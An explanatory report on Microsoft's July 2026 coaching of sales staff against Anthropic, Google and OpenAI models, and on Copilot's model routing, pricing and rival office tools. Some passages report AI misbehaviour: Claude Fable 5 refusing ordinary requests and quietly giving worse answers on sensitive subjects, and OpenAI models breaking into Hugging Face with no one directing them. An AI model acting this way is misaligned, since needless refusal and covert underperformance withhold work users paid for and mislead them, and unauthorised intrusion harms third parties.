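# Microsoft's 2026 instruction to its sales staff to stress the weaknesses of Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's models

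## What Microsoft told its sales staff, and how it is tied to the companies it criticised

In July 2026, at an internal strategy meeting for fiscal year 2027 (FY27), which began on 1 July, Microsoft executives coached the company's sales force to point out shortcomings in AI products from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI when selling Microsoft's assistant, Copilot. Software companies often train salespeople to criticise rivals, but this meeting made news because Anthropic and OpenAI both supply models that run inside Copilot, and because Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI.

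### The products

Microsoft 365 Copilot, or Copilot for short, is an AI assistant for businesses that works inside Word, Excel, Outlook and Microsoft's other office apps. An employee can ask it in plain language to draft a letter, build a spreadsheet or summarise a long email exchange. Employers pay for a licence, or seat, for each user. In October 2026 Copilot had more than 30 million corporate users, over twice as many as at the start of the year, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, a newsletter post on Copilot's history. A month later Microsoft also put Word, Excel and PowerPoint inside Copilot, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Microsoft launches Office in Copilot, with Word, Excel and PowerPoint*.

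Claude is the name of both a family of AI models from Anthropic and the assistant Anthropic sells on top of them. Google likewise uses the name Gemini for both its models and its assistant, while OpenAI calls its models GPT and its assistant ChatGPT. The shared names make it easy to confuse a model, which is the trained AI system, with a product, which combines a model with software, data access and controls. Claude models run inside Copilot, where Microsoft supplies the rest of the product. The Claude assistant competes with Copilot, and Anthropic also offers it as an add-in that runs within Office apps such as Excel.

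Microsoft also trains its own models, called MAI after its Microsoft AI division. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads that work, presented seven of them in June 2026 at Build, Microsoft's developer conference. In an interview quoted in The Next Web's *Microsoft's AI chief says the company wants to “eliminate” what it pays*, Suleyman called Anthropic "extremely expensive" and said Microsoft wanted to reduce its payments to the company and eventually stop them. Microsoft has said publicly that the MAI models are less sophisticated than the best frontier models, the most capable and usually most expensive ones available at a given time. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft is reportedly ditching OpenAI’s and Anthropic’s AI models* (2026) noted this a week before the sales meeting, when news came that Microsoft was already sending some Excel and Outlook requests to the MAI models.

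### The meeting of 14 July 2026

By most accounts the meeting took place on Tuesday 14 July. The Next Web's *Microsoft is coaching its salespeople to talk down the models* and Sunil's *Microsoft trains sales staff to steer customers away from OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) both give the day as Tuesday, and IT之家's *微软主动出击推销自家AI，销售要掌握OpenAI、谷歌、Anthropic的不足* (2026) gives the date as 14 July. CXM's *Microsoft’s Sales Team Reportedly Gets a New Target* gives 15 July, but CXM probably confused the meeting's date with that of Bloomberg's story, which IT之家 dates to 15 July.

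Bloomberg News first reported the story, in an article by Brody Ford, and TechCrunch followed it up. The fullest summary of the Bloomberg article is PYMNTS's *Microsoft Coaches Sales Staff to Challenge OpenAI and Anthropic*, which says the article was based on internal documents. The other accounts retell Bloomberg, TechCrunch or both, so they do not independently confirm the story. What outsiders know of the meeting comes from Bloomberg's reading of Microsoft's documents, and none of the retellings reproduces a slide or a table of results. TechCrunch asked Microsoft and Anthropic for comment, and according to The Next Web neither had replied by publication. The accounts carry no response from OpenAI or Google.

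Three executives feature in them. Jay Parikh, an executive vice president, told the staff that the story to tell customers throughout FY27 was "Everyone else is selling parts — we're selling the full end-to-end system." By parts Parikh presumably meant a model or an assistant bought alone. PYMNTS describes the system as a platform on which a business can fine-tune AI applications (train a model further for its own purposes), deploy them and monitor them. TechRadar's *Everyone else is selling parts — we’re selling the full end-to-end system* adds cloud computing and security, and includes other companies' models in Microsoft's bundle. On that reading, Parikh's argument does not require the rivals' models to be bad, and a salesperson could use it to sell a version of Copilot that runs on Claude.

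Jacob Andreou, who went further and compared Copilot with its rival at the July meeting, was also the executive responsible for improving Copilot. Then 33 and formerly of Snap, the company behind Snapchat, he had become executive vice president for Copilot after one year at Microsoft. *The 33-year-old ex-Snap exec Nadella is trusting to fix Copilot* (Constantin, 2026) puts his organisation at 11,000 people and describes a merger of its consumer and business teams. *The 33-year-old executive Satya Nadella is trusting to save Microsoft's AI strategy* (Herrera, 2026) likewise presents the job as retooling a pivotal product.

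In the presentation, Andreou compared Copilot and Claude side by side in Microsoft's office apps and said Claude was slower and less accurate. Andreou also said Claude lacked the proper security integrations, meaning connections to a company's existing controls on identity, file permissions, data labels and audit logs. The Copilot team, Andreou told the staff, was working to make the app more competitive against such rivals.

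It is unclear how much of this is in Andreou's own words. Sunil prints the three charges in quotation marks. The Next Web uses almost the same words without quotation marks, and PYMNTS words them differently, saying Claude lacks the robust integrations that enterprise work needs. Most likely, a reporter paraphrased Andreou and one retelling then turned the paraphrase into a quotation. All these accounts include the three charges, so the evidence supports the charges but not their exact wording. Parikh's slogan appears as a direct quotation, with the same wording, in several accounts.

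It is also unclear whether Andreou was comparing products or models. The Next Web, Sunil and PYMNTS all describe a comparison of Copilot with Claude, which sounds like a comparison of products, but all three then write that the rival "model" was slower and less accurate. If Andreou meant the model, Microsoft was disparaging a component that it ships. If Andreou meant the Claude assistant or its add-in, the same Claude model might do well inside Copilot and badly outside it, because the surrounding software differs. The second reading better fits a side-by-side demonstration in Office, but the accounts do not include enough detail to confirm it. They also omit which version of Claude Andreou used, what the tasks were, how many there were and how large the gap was.

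Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said that tracking AI spending and being able to use cheaper models would be a main concern for customers over the coming year. He gave the example of Unilever, the consumer goods company, which had moved from an unnamed frontier model to a cheaper Microsoft one. Outlook Business summarises the meeting's overall message as lower costs, stronger security and a complete platform.

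Around the same time, Nadella criticised Anthropic in front of engineers at a separate meeting. Tolomia (2026), in *Microsoft's Satya Nadella slammed Anthropic's AI model restrictions*, reports his complaint that Anthropic's Fable model refuses requests in ways that make no sense in a tool for creating things. The accounts of the sales meeting do not include this complaint.

Claude is the only product for which any account reports a specific criticism, although headlines and opening paragraphs name Google, OpenAI and Anthropic together as targets. Against Gemini and the GPT models, the accounts report only the general claims that Microsoft's models are cheaper and more efficient and that the rivals lack a complete system. The internal documents may contain more. The one comparison with Gemini that reporters have attributed to Nadella favours Google. The Information, a technology news site,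 wrote in an article about training funds for Copilot customers that Nadella had privately worried that Copilot was worse than Gemini at connecting to other applications to carry out complex tasks.

### The partnership with OpenAI

Google does not supply models to Copilot, so Microsoft can criticise Gemini as an ordinary competitor. Its relationship with OpenAI is much older and more complicated. OpenAI was already using Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service, before Microsoft made its first investment, of $1 billion, in 2019. The total had grown to more than $13 billion by the time Neowin published *Microsoft explores Anthropic AI to reduce OpenAI dependence*. In exchange for money and computing power, as Sunil explains, Microsoft had exclusive access to OpenAI's models and to its API, the interface through which other companies' software uses those models. OpenAI also ran its systems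 only on Azure. In January 2025, Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to host OpenAI's systems in exchange for a right of first refusal on OpenAI's future cloud contracts.

Microsoft worried about losing OpenAI to a competitor before it first invested in the company. In emails from that time, extracts of which Sherwood News has published, executives were unimpressed by OpenAI's early work but feared that ending Microsoft's support would drive it to Amazon. Less than five years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, one of the executives, Eric Horvitz, wrote that in the worst case OpenAI would "ditch Azure for AWS" (Amazon's cloud service), speak badly of Microsoft, and then produce a big innovation that Microsoft's competitors would share.

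The investment gave Microsoft its first widely used AI assistant. In February 2023 Microsoft launched Bing Chat, a search assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-4, and renamed it Copilot that November. The same month, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and Nadella immediately offered to hire Altman and the OpenAI team. The workplace version of Copilot ran mainly on OpenAI's models until the autumn of 2025.

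Microsoft and OpenAI have competed for customers despite their partnership. OpenAI sells directly to businesses, and Holmes, in *OpenAI and Microsoft Are Partners, Until They Vie for the Same Customers*, described salespeople from both companies pitching to the same buyers. A Microsoft salesperson who lost a customer to OpenAI lost the sale, even if Microsoft's investment in OpenAI gained from it. The two sales teams were therefore competing before the July meeting and before Microsoft's effort to replace its partners' models.

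### How Claude came into Copilot

Microsoft added Anthropic's models to Copilot because customers were unhappy with the assistant. In the summer of 2025 they were telling Microsoft that it had bugs and handled automated tasks in Excel and PowerPoint poorly, according to The Information's *How Microsoft’s New Office Chief Fixed Copilot and Won Over Nadella*. Charles Lamanna, then a president at Microsoft, proposed to Nadella that the company pay Anthropic for its models and use them in Copilot.

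"At the time, that was heresy," Lamanna later said, in a remark Parekh quotes from the same article. Microsoft could run OpenAI's models at no extra cost, whereas each request to Claude would add an expense. Judson Althoff, who heads Microsoft's commercial business, objected to the price. Lamanna won the argument with demonstrations in which Anthropic's models did better at the mathematics in Excel and made better-looking PowerPoint slides. Lamanna also wanted to avoid "model monogamy", or building Copilot around a single supplier, because it would make the product too dependent on how that supplier's models behaved.

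The demonstrations are weak evidence of how good the models were, because Lamanna chose them to persuade Nadella and the story comes from a favourable profile written more than a year later. They are better evidence of what Microsoft's leadership believed. In 2025 it accepted a new cost because it judged that Claude models would improve Copilot in the office apps. About a year later, Andreou called Claude slower and less accurate in the same apps. Both judgements can be right, since Andreou may have been talking about Claude outside Copilot, and models change quickly. Parekh writes that OpenAI's models had caught up with Anthropic's by October 2026.

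Microsoft announced the change on 24 September 2025. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Partners With OpenAI Rival Anthropic on AI Copilot* (2025) reported that from that day business users could switch between OpenAI and Anthropic models for certain functions, including research assistance and help building customised AI tools. Anthropic was already a supplier for GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's separate assistant for programmers, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Will Use Anthropic Models in Office 365 Copilot*. The same article notes that Anthropic's models ran on Amazon's cloud, so Microsoft would be paying for a service hosted by its largest competitor in cloud computing.

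Microsoft's spending on Anthropic's models grew quickly, and in January 2026 it was on course to reach about $500 million a year, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Spending on Anthropic Approaches $500 Million a Year*. The article also reports that Azure salespeople could count sales of Anthropic's models towards their quotas. Microsoft was therefore rewarding part of its sales force for selling Claude models half a year before it coached salespeople to criticise Claude. The incentive and the coaching do not strictly conflict, because Azure customers buy models to build their own software while Copilot customers buy a finished assistant, but a company that buys both could hear quite different opinions of Claude from Microsoft.

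In March 2026 Microsoft went further and launched a new product built on Anthropic's technology, Copilot Cowork (Kahn 2026, *Microsoft unveils Copilot Cowork agents built on Anthropic’s AI*). It uses AI agents, which are programs that carry out whole tasks with little supervision, and resembles Anthropic's own Claude Cowork. Microsoft also had Claude check the work of OpenAI's models in Researcher, Copilot's tool for longer investigations. Microsoft's own engineers had become heavy users of Claude, though The Next Web says the company has since cut back their use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

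Microsoft kept using Anthropic's models after the July meeting. In October 2026 it was on track to pay Anthropic more than $2 billion a year to power Copilot, at least four times the January rate, despite a deliberate shift back towards OpenAI. Copilot's "agent mode", in which models reason for longer about a task in Office, had by then become the default setting, and Lamanna had it rely more on OpenAI's models because Microsoft can run those for free. Parekh says Lamanna now runs both Office and Copilot, with about 25,000 people, more than triple the number a year before.

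### Althoff's email and the end of exclusivity

Microsoft had given its sales staff arguments against a partner before the July meeting. Althoff, who had objected to the cost of Anthropic's models, emailed them talking points about Frontier, a new OpenAI product that helps businesses automate office tasks across different applications, including Microsoft's. Two employees who received the email told The Information that Althoff described Microsoft as uniquely positioned to compete with Frontier and listed possible advantages of Microsoft's tools for managing AI agents.

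Althoff sent the email on a Friday, but the exact date is uncertain. He probably wrote it within weeks of OpenAI's launch of Frontier in early February 2026, well before the July meeting, because The Information describes the product as new. The email covered only one OpenAI product and one category of software, while the executives in July gave salespeople a general case against three companies, based mainly on cost and security.

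The legal basis of the partnership was also about to change during those months. On 27 February 2026, when OpenAI announced new funding and new partners, it and Microsoft said in a joint statement that the news did not change the terms between them (OpenAI, 2026). By April OpenAI was complaining about those terms to its own employees, just as Microsoft's executives criticised a partner internally that year. Denise Dresser, OpenAI's new head of revenue, wrote in an internal memo that Microsoft had been holding the company back, and that demand from business customers through its recent partnership with Amazon's cloud was "frankly staggering". Dresser also attacked Anthropic in the memo, whose contents Axios published on 13 April in *OpenAI rips Anthropic, distances itself from Microsoft* (2026).

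About two weeks later, Microsoft and OpenAI amended their agreement to drop the exclusivity clause, which left OpenAI free to sell through Microsoft's competitors. Amazon began offering OpenAI's models on its cloud soon afterwards, so part of what Horvitz had feared before the first investment happened. The Next Web presents the amendment as the structural change behind the July meeting, because Microsoft had less reason to hold back from selling against OpenAI once OpenAI could sell to Microsoft's rivals. This is the outlet's inference, and no Microsoft executive gives that reason in the accounts. Althoff also probably sent the email while exclusivity was still in force, which is a reason not to give the amendment too much weight.

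Microsoft still owns about 27% of OpenAI, and OpenAI has committed to spending $250 billion on Azure. Microsoft also retains access to OpenAI's frontier models and agent products through 2032, which Nadella told investors it would "fully exploit", as eWeek's *Nadella Says Microsoft Will ‘Exploit’ Its New OpenAI Deal* (2026) reported on 30 April.

These terms give Microsoft different interests in its two suppliers. Microsoft pays Anthropic when Copilot uses Claude, but pays no extra fee when it uses an OpenAI model. If a customer leaves Copilot for ChatGPT, Microsoft loses the subscription but still owns a share of OpenAI. This may be why the one detailed comparison in July was with Claude. A simpler possible explanation is that Claude was the rival Microsoft's salespeople encountered most often in Office.

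## Microsoft's case: businesses need a complete system, and models are replaceable parts

Parikh's slogan at the July meeting was that rivals sell "parts" and Microsoft sells the whole system. Microsoft had already made this argument in public. The fuller version appears in *Introducing the First Frontier Suite built on Intelligence + Trust*, Microsoft's March 2026 announcement of a new office bundle, and in Nadella's interviews and earnings calls that summer. Its premise is that a model on its own can do little for a business. Microsoft wrote in the announcement that models can draft documents and spreadsheets, but "they do not understand work".

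### The work around a model

A company that buys only access to a model has to connect it to the files and emails that contain information about its customers, budgets and past decisions. It also has to make sure that an employee who asks about salaries sees only the figures that employee is allowed to see, and keep a record of what the model did. The company must manage the bill too, which can grow quickly because suppliers usually charge by the token, a short piece of text, and agents use a great many tokens. When a better model comes out, the company has to test it and move everything across. Microsoft thinks most customers would rather not do this work, and said in the announcement that customers did not want "multiple tools stitched together".

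Microsoft has products for these jobs. Work IQ gives Copilot context from a user's emails, files, meetings and chats. Agent 365 lets IT and security staff monitor and control AI agents through the systems they already use for employees. Foundry is for companies that want to build their own AI software. On the earnings call of 29 July, two weeks after the sales meeting, Nadella told an anecdote about several products working together, which helps explain the slogan "end-to-end" (Microsoft, 2026). He said he had given Copilot a financial analyst's PDF and asked for a dashboard. Copilot organised the data in Fabric, Microsoft's data service, added current figures from company filings, put the code on GitHub and registered the result with Agent 365. An office worker, a data engineer and a programmer could each find their part of the work in the tool they normally use.

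Copilot Cowork is the clearest example of this argument. According to Kahn, it launched with the same Claude model and the same harness (the software that lets a model use tools and limits what it may do) as Anthropic's Claude Cowork. Any advantage over Claude Cowork had to come from what Microsoft added to them. Jared Spataro, who markets Microsoft's workplace AI, told Kahn in March that Copilot Cowork ran in the cloud, inside the customer's own Microsoft 365 account, and could use Work IQ. Claude Cowork ran on the user's device and, Spataro said, had no access to company data in the cloud. This was the same case Parikh made, four months before the sales meeting, but Spataro also called Claude Cowork "a fantastic tool".

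In the March announcement, Microsoft also called Copilot faster and more accurate than products built on "models and connectors alone", but gave no measurements. Andreou used similar wording in July. Microsoft was clearly comparing products in March, since the same announcement said Claude was available in Copilot's main chat. That makes it somewhat more likely that Andreou was comparing products too.

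Microsoft's argument is strongest against a company that sells only a model. Anthropic and OpenAI also sell finished assistants, so the argument's strength against them depends on how much of the work around the model those assistants already do.

### How Copilot chooses a model

A model is replaceable only if the rest of the product also works with other models. Copilot works with several through model routing, in which software sends each request to one of them.

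The customer's administrator first decides which suppliers employees may use. When Claude first came to Copilot, Microsoft (2025) said that the Claude models ran outside its own environments and under Anthropic's terms. Administrators now have to approve Anthropic as a "subprocessor", a company that handles data on Microsoft's behalf, and Microsoft warns that customers will lose access to the Anthropic models if they don't. Christian Buckley writes in buckleyPLANET's *Grok Bot versus Claude* (2026) that Claude is already turned on in most commercial Copilot accounts.

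Next, the employee writes a request and may choose a model from a menu. In Excel the menu starts on Auto, according to Microsoft's *Copilot in Excel tips*, and the alternatives are models from OpenAI and Anthropic. In August 2026, Word offered two Claude models and two versions of GPT, one quick and one slower but more thorough. Office Watch's *Which Copilot Model Should You Use in Word?* says that Microsoft explained these options poorly and that they changed while the article was being written. In September Microsoft began adding Grok, from Elon Musk's AI company, to Word, Excel and PowerPoint, starting with customers in its early-access programme. Outlook and Teams only offer automatic model selection, according to the University of Alabama at Birmingham's guide *Microsoft 365 Copilot adds access to multiple AI models*.

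If the employee leaves the menu on Auto, as most Office users do, the router chooses the model. Parekh writes that Lamanna's teams built the router around their own language model, and that it selects the cheapest model that can do the job without a loss of quality. The selected model uses context, memory and tools that Microsoft keeps outside it, so switching models should leave them intact. One product can also divide a long job among models. Nadella said on the Microsoft call that in the company's new security system, a small MAI model does 90% of the tasks and a frontier model does the rest.

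An office worker can therefore choose among OpenAI, Anthropic and, in some companies, Grok. The menu Buckley describes includes neither Gemini nor Microsoft's MAI models, but Microsoft sends some requests to MAI anyway, so an employee may be using a Microsoft model without having picked one. Companies that build their own software can choose from more than 11,000 models on Foundry, including some from Mistral, a French developer. Nadella said the number of customers building with models from several suppliers had grown fivefold since January, and named the clothing company Levi Strauss as one that uses both OpenAI and Anthropic on Foundry.

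Auto also gives Microsoft a conflict of interest. When the router picks a cheaper model, Microsoft's costs fall, but a customer who pays a fixed price per seat gains nothing directly. Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, told investors on the same call that using a wider range of models was "a margin improvement opportunity". Nadella presents Auto as common sense. In Windows Central's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says AI tokenmaxxing is costly*, he advises against using "frontier models for non-frontier problems". That is reasonable advice for a short email, but a customer building a financial model has to trust Microsoft's judgement of when the cheap option is good enough, or override it.

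Nadella also told investors that in Microsoft's system "every model is substitutable", which seems too strong. According to Microsoft's own documentation, its Word, Excel and PowerPoint Agents, which create files from a request, run only on Anthropic's models and stop working if an administrator blocks those models. Ben Thompson, who interviewed Nadella in June for Stratechery's *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies*, could find no documentation for running Copilot Cowork on another company's models. Microsoft may have widened the choice since, but some of its most ambitious features depended on a single outside supplier, Anthropic, which Andreou singled out.

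### Why Microsoft warns against relying on one model

One reason is that the best model keeps changing. "Every 60 days at least, there's a new king of the hill," Spataro told Kahn, and a company tied to one supplier has to wait for that supplier to catch up. Lamanna objected to "model monogamy" because instructions that suit one model may work badly with another, which makes switching harder even when the contract allows it. Microsoft had run into this problem itself.

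Nadella applied the same reasoning to customers on the July call. Karl Keirstead, an analyst at the bank UBS, asked how Microsoft would benefit if businesses moved to open and custom models, given its large exposure to the frontier labs. Nadella answered that models should be "an input" and should not extract a company's knowledge. He said businesses should keep the harness separate from the model so that they can swap any model at any time. He wanted them to use several frontier models, along with cheaper models and perhaps one of their own. Hood answered Keirstead's question more directly, saying that demand for Azure grows whichever model the customer chooses.

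The remark about extracting knowledge refers to a blog post Nadella had published two weeks earlier. Nolan (2026) reports in *Big Tech's top executives warn enterprises are giving away too much* that, according to Nadella, businesses not only pay AI labs for tokens but also give them know-how through their prompts and especially their corrections when the model is wrong. He argued that a lab that learned from enough corrections could one day compete with the customer. Nolan's article contains no evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic trains models on its business customers' corrections, so the argument is better read as a warning about incentives than as a description of current practice.

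In the Stratechery interview, Nadella proposes that a company write private tests of what good work looks like in its own business and update them whenever a model fails. The company would then run competing models on the tests and switch to whichever does best. That way, it could judge a new model without relying on public rankings or a salesperson's comparison.

Models can also become unavailable. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' use of two advanced models, and Anthropic disabled them for all customers in response, according to Particle.news' *Nadella Urges Firms to Build Private Learning Loops*. Claude Fable 5 did not return until 1 July. Nolan writes that the episode made companies consider using more than one supplier. The shutdown is the best evidence for Microsoft's position, because a business that had built an important process on Fable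 alone would suddenly have lost it.

Nadella pointed investors to a different incident, in which OpenAI models, with no person directing them, had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Nadella Touts AI Model Choice, Resilience*). He said a company might need a second model to repair the damage done by the first, and that "you can't be subject to the refusals of one model".

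### Nadella's criticism of Claude Fable 5

That last remark echoed his complaint about Fable to Copilot's engineers on Wednesday 15 July, the day after the sales meeting by most accounts. Nadella told them that Fable refused "for any random thing" and asked when they had last had a creation tool "so editorially controlled", according to a copy of his remarks that CNBC obtained and Tolomia quotes. He also told the engineers it made no economic sense for two companies to own the world's AI capability while everyone else rented it.

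In EMARKETER's *Microsoft CEO’s Claude Fable critique exposes the risks of AI model lock-in*, the complaint is that Fable, instead of refusing, sometimes quietly gave worse answers when it detected work on sensitive subjects such as advanced AI research or cybersecurity. Tolomia cites an Anthropic support page saying that an earlier version of the model may handle such requests, which probably explains the worse answers. A user could therefore pay for Fable and, on some subjects, get an older model's answer without realising it. Copilot's Auto setting also sends some requests to weaker models, though mainly to save money, and in many apps the user can pick another model instead.

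Anthropic said the restrictions were for safety and affected only a small share of traffic, according to ChatAI's *Microsoft Restricts Internal Access to Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5*. The concern is presumably that a very capable model could help people attack computer systems or build dangerous AI. The restrictions became tighter when Anthropic restored Fable on 1 July, after the government's export-control order. Anthropic acknowledged then that the new safeguards would flag somewhat more harmless requests than the old ones. Nadella's complaint about needless refusals therefore had a factual basis, although Anthropic had already disclosed the problem.

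The restrictions may not matter to a typical Copilot customer, since few people writing letters or building budgets ask about large-scale model development. Microsoft's engineers do, because the company trains its own models, so Nadella was speaking to people unusually likely to run into the restrictions. Microsoft had also limited its employees' use of Fable in June for a separate reason, Anthropic's requirement to keep data for at least 30 days (Hale, 2026, *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns*).

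Nadella was criticising a company in which Microsoft owns a stake. In November 2025 Microsoft committed $5 billion to Anthropic, which promised to spend $30 billion on Azure, and in the quarter before the July call Microsoft recorded a $3.2 billion gain on the investment. Microsoft therefore has a financial interest in Anthropic's success, but the criticism helped it sell an alternative. EMARKETER calls it a keen assessment of Fable's safeguards that "conveniently steers users to Microsoft's Foundry".

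### The E7 bundle

The fullest version of the system on sale is Microsoft 365 E7, which Microsoft launched on 1 May 2026 at $99 per user per month. It combines four products that Microsoft also sells separately, at the monthly prices Kahn lists:

| Product | What it provides | Price per user |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 E5 | The premium office suite, with security tools | $60 |
| Copilot | The AI assistant | $30 |
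| Agent 365 | Monitoring and control of AI agents | $15 |
| Entra Suite | Network access, identity protection and governance | $12 |
| All four, bought separately | | $117 |
| E7 | All four | $99 |

E7 saves a company $18, or about 15%, but only if it wants all four. Many large customers will be comparing E7 with E5 plus Copilot, which costs $90. SAMexpert's *Microsoft 365 E7 licensing* points out that E7 gives them another $27 worth of products for $9. The extra $9 a month per employee is a good price only for a company that needs to manage AI agents. Promotional discounts lower the price of E7 to $89.10 for buyers of ten or more seats and to $84.15 for some larger orders.

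Some customers will pay more than the $99 seat price, especially if they give a lot of work to agents. In March, Spataro told Kahn that customers wanted to pay per user "right now" and were not asking to pay by consumption. But in July Microsoft introduced usage-based billing for Copilot Cowork, and Nadella told investors that the business was moving from charging per seat to charging for both seats and consumption.

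### Dependence on Microsoft

One objection is that a customer who follows this advice exchanges dependence on a model supplier for dependence on Microsoft. tbreak's *Microsoft is done pretending it isn’t competing with its own AI partners* paraphrases Nadella's message as advice to build agents on Microsoft and treat the underlying model as a removable component. Microsoft sells the platform that customers would keep and, increasingly, the models as well. Nolan likewise observes that Nadella was recommending the kind of cloud environment that Microsoft sells.

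In the March announcement, Microsoft said Copilot worked openly across clouds and data services "without locking customers in". The claim has some basis, since Agent 365 can manage agents built with other companies' software and Copilot customers can choose models from Microsoft's competitors. But most Copilot customers already depend on Microsoft for their documents, email and employee accounts, and the bundle mainly deepens that dependence. Some will welcome that. Zac Paulson, of the technology provider ABM Technology Group, told Millward it was "emotionally taxing" to go to 27 different places for IT products and that he preferred to make Microsoft the one place. Paulson's company sells Microsoft's products, but dealing with that many suppliers is a real inconvenience.

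But being able to change the model does not make it easy to leave the platform. In Nadella's dashboard example, the data, the code and the record of the agent all ended up in Microsoft products. If models are interchangeable and a company's memory and context sit in the layer around them, then the supplier of that layer is the hardest to replace. In September, Lamanna also predicted that most business software will end up running behind AI agents and will lose pricing power and customer loyalty as a result (Bishop, 2026, *Agents are very harsh customers*). Some of that power would presumably pass to whoever supplies the agent, which gives Microsoft good reason to want that role and customers good reason to choose the supplier carefully.

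Customers who follow Nadella's advice furthest also have fewer models to choose from. In the Stratechery interview, Thompson said that the deepest customisation, training a model on a company's own work, was possible only with MAI models, and Nadella replied, "That's correct." A company that invested heavily in such a model would rely on Microsoft for the model as well as everything around it.

Microsoft's argument against depending on a single model is therefore sound, but it doesn't show that businesses need Microsoft to avoid that dependence. EMARKETER notes that Amazon and Google also run marketplaces where customers can switch between models. A company can write the private tests Nadella recommends wherever it buys its AI. It will be better protected if it keeps those tests and the records of its agents' work in a form it can move to another platform.

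## The rivals' case: the strongest models, in assistants that are not tied to one company's apps

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have not replied to the July pitch, so their case has to come from their products and what their executives say about them. That material supports two claims: a company that trains a model can put the model's newest abilities into products before anyone else, and a business that uses software from many suppliers is better off with an assistant that works in all of it.

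### Claude inside Microsoft's and Google's apps

Anthropic sells add-ins for Excel, PowerPoint, Word and Outlook. Claude can edit the open file directly, so the user does not have to copy text back and forth. According to Anthropic's *Claude for M365 overview*, it can write formulas and build pivot tables in Excel, mark its edits as tracked changes in Word, and make slides from a company's template in PowerPoint. In Outlook it sorts messages and drafts replies, but sends nothing until the user clicks.

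The four add-ins share one conversation. Anthropic's *Collaborate with Claude across Excel, PowerPoint, Word and Outlook* describes an employee who opens an email attachment, has Claude draft a memo about it in Word, builds the supporting analysis in Excel and turns the result into a presentation, without explaining the task again at each step. If the employee later changes an assumption in the spreadsheet, Anthropic says, the chart in the presentation and the number in the memo change too. Microsoft makes much the same promise for Copilot. Anthropic gives no error rates, so the example doesn't show how reliably the add-ins work.

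Anthropic also handles some of the work surrounding the model that Microsoft says customers cannot easily do themselves. Security staff can send records of prompts and of the documents Claude consulted to their own monitoring systems. A company can pay for the add-ins through a Claude account, or connect them to Claude models running on Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. Anthropic can therefore supply the assistant an employee sees in Excel while Microsoft is paid to run the model.

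In October 2026 Anthropic released a similar add-on for Google Docs, Sheets and Slides, as a public beta for all paying customers. By default, Claude shows each proposed change on a card and waits for approval, according to Anthropic's *Claude now works with Google Docs, Sheets, and Slides* (2026). The add-on has the same models, connections to other software and saved instructions as the main Claude assistant, so a team that has saved instructions for formatting its quarterly review can reuse them there. It is the best evidence that Claude is not tied to one company's apps, since the same assistant now edits files in both main office suites.

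Anthropic's agents can do more than the add-ins. Claude Cowork, introduced in January 2026, can operate other companies' software, including Excel and PowerPoint, to finish a task by itself.

### The November 2026 launch

On 10 November 2026, shortly before its shares went on sale to the public, Anthropic launched a set of office tools of its own:

- Claude Sheets is a spreadsheet that a team edits together with Claude and can export to Excel.
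- Claude Whiteboards turns a group's discussion into a plan with dates and owners.
- Claude Data builds dashboards from the systems where companies keep their figures, such as Snowflake and Salesforce.
- Interactive connectors let companies such as Adobe and Atlassian embed their apps inside Claude.
- Claude Meetings adds Claude to a video call as a visible participant that can start work while people are still talking.

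Meetings was the least finished of Anthropic's new office tools. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic launches new suits of AI office productivity tools*, describes it as a beta for business plans that works first with Google Meet. Anthropic's *Working with Claude Sheets, Whiteboards, and Interactive Connectors* (2026) says only that it is coming soon.

Ami Vora, Anthropic's chief product officer, said at the launch that programmers could now hand whole tasks to AI, but most other teams' work had largely stayed the same. Anthropic says this is because a programmer's AI can find what it needs in the code, while other employees' information is scattered across emails, apps and drives. To reach that information, Anthropic offers connectors built on the Model Context Protocol, an open standard it introduced for linking AI to other software. Forlini reports that more than 9,000 apps are available this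 way, but Anthropic's figure counts both connectors and plugins, including some built by outside developers.

Microsoft similarly argues that a model on its own lacks context about a company's work. Microsoft wants companies to keep that work in Microsoft 365, where Copilot can use it, while Anthropic connects Claude to wherever they already keep it.

For the most demanding spreadsheet work, Anthropic recommends using Claude inside Excel rather than its own Sheets. Nicholas Lin, who leads Anthropic's products for office workers, told Bloomberg that Sheets was fairly basic and not meant for complex work such as financial modelling, for which the add-ins were more effective, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic将发布办公套件整合AI功能 对抗微软、谷歌* (2026). Lin also said that Microsoft's and Google's products still had their place, especially for advanced business uses. The Information's *Microsoft Data Shows Claude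 Is Stalling Against Copilot in Office* reports that the launch still worried some of Microsoft's investors, but that Microsoft's internal usage data looked less threatening.

Anthropic sells Claude for office work directly, rather than leaving that work to Copilot and collecting Microsoft's payments. According to Forlini, it wanted more paying customers beyond programmers before its share sale. It probably also wanted control, because Microsoft decides which requests inside Copilot go to Claude, and by October Microsoft was moving work back to OpenAI's models because they cost it less. Anthropic also had little to lose. Microsoft was paying roughly $2 billion a year for Claude in Copilot, about 2.5% of Anthropic's sales, which were running at an annual rate of $81 billion at the end of October, according to 凤凰网.

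### OpenAI's Frontier

OpenAI built Frontier, its platform for office agents, for tasks that involve several companies' software. Dealing with an overdue invoice, for example, might mean looking up the customer in Salesforce, checking the payment in an accounting system and drafting an email in Outlook. An agent confined to one company's software could do only part of that job.

A company with hundreds of such agents has to control and monitor them, and Microsoft sells Agent 365 for that job. Kahn (2026) writes in *Microsoft lost its way in the AI race* that Frontier offers many of the capabilities Microsoft was building into its own tools for creating, deploying and monitoring agents, and that Anthropic was moving the same way with its Claude Managed Agents service. That overlap explains why Althoff sent salespeople talking points about Frontier.

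Frontier competes with Microsoft for the layer around the model, the part Microsoft tells customers to keep. Kahn calls the labs' move into that layer a possible flaw in Microsoft's strategy. Althoff answered that businesses would not replace their office, programming and security systems "every time a new model drops". That is probably true, but customers don't have to replace those systems to use Frontier or Claude's add-ins. They can keep Word, Excel and Outlook and pay another company for the assistant.

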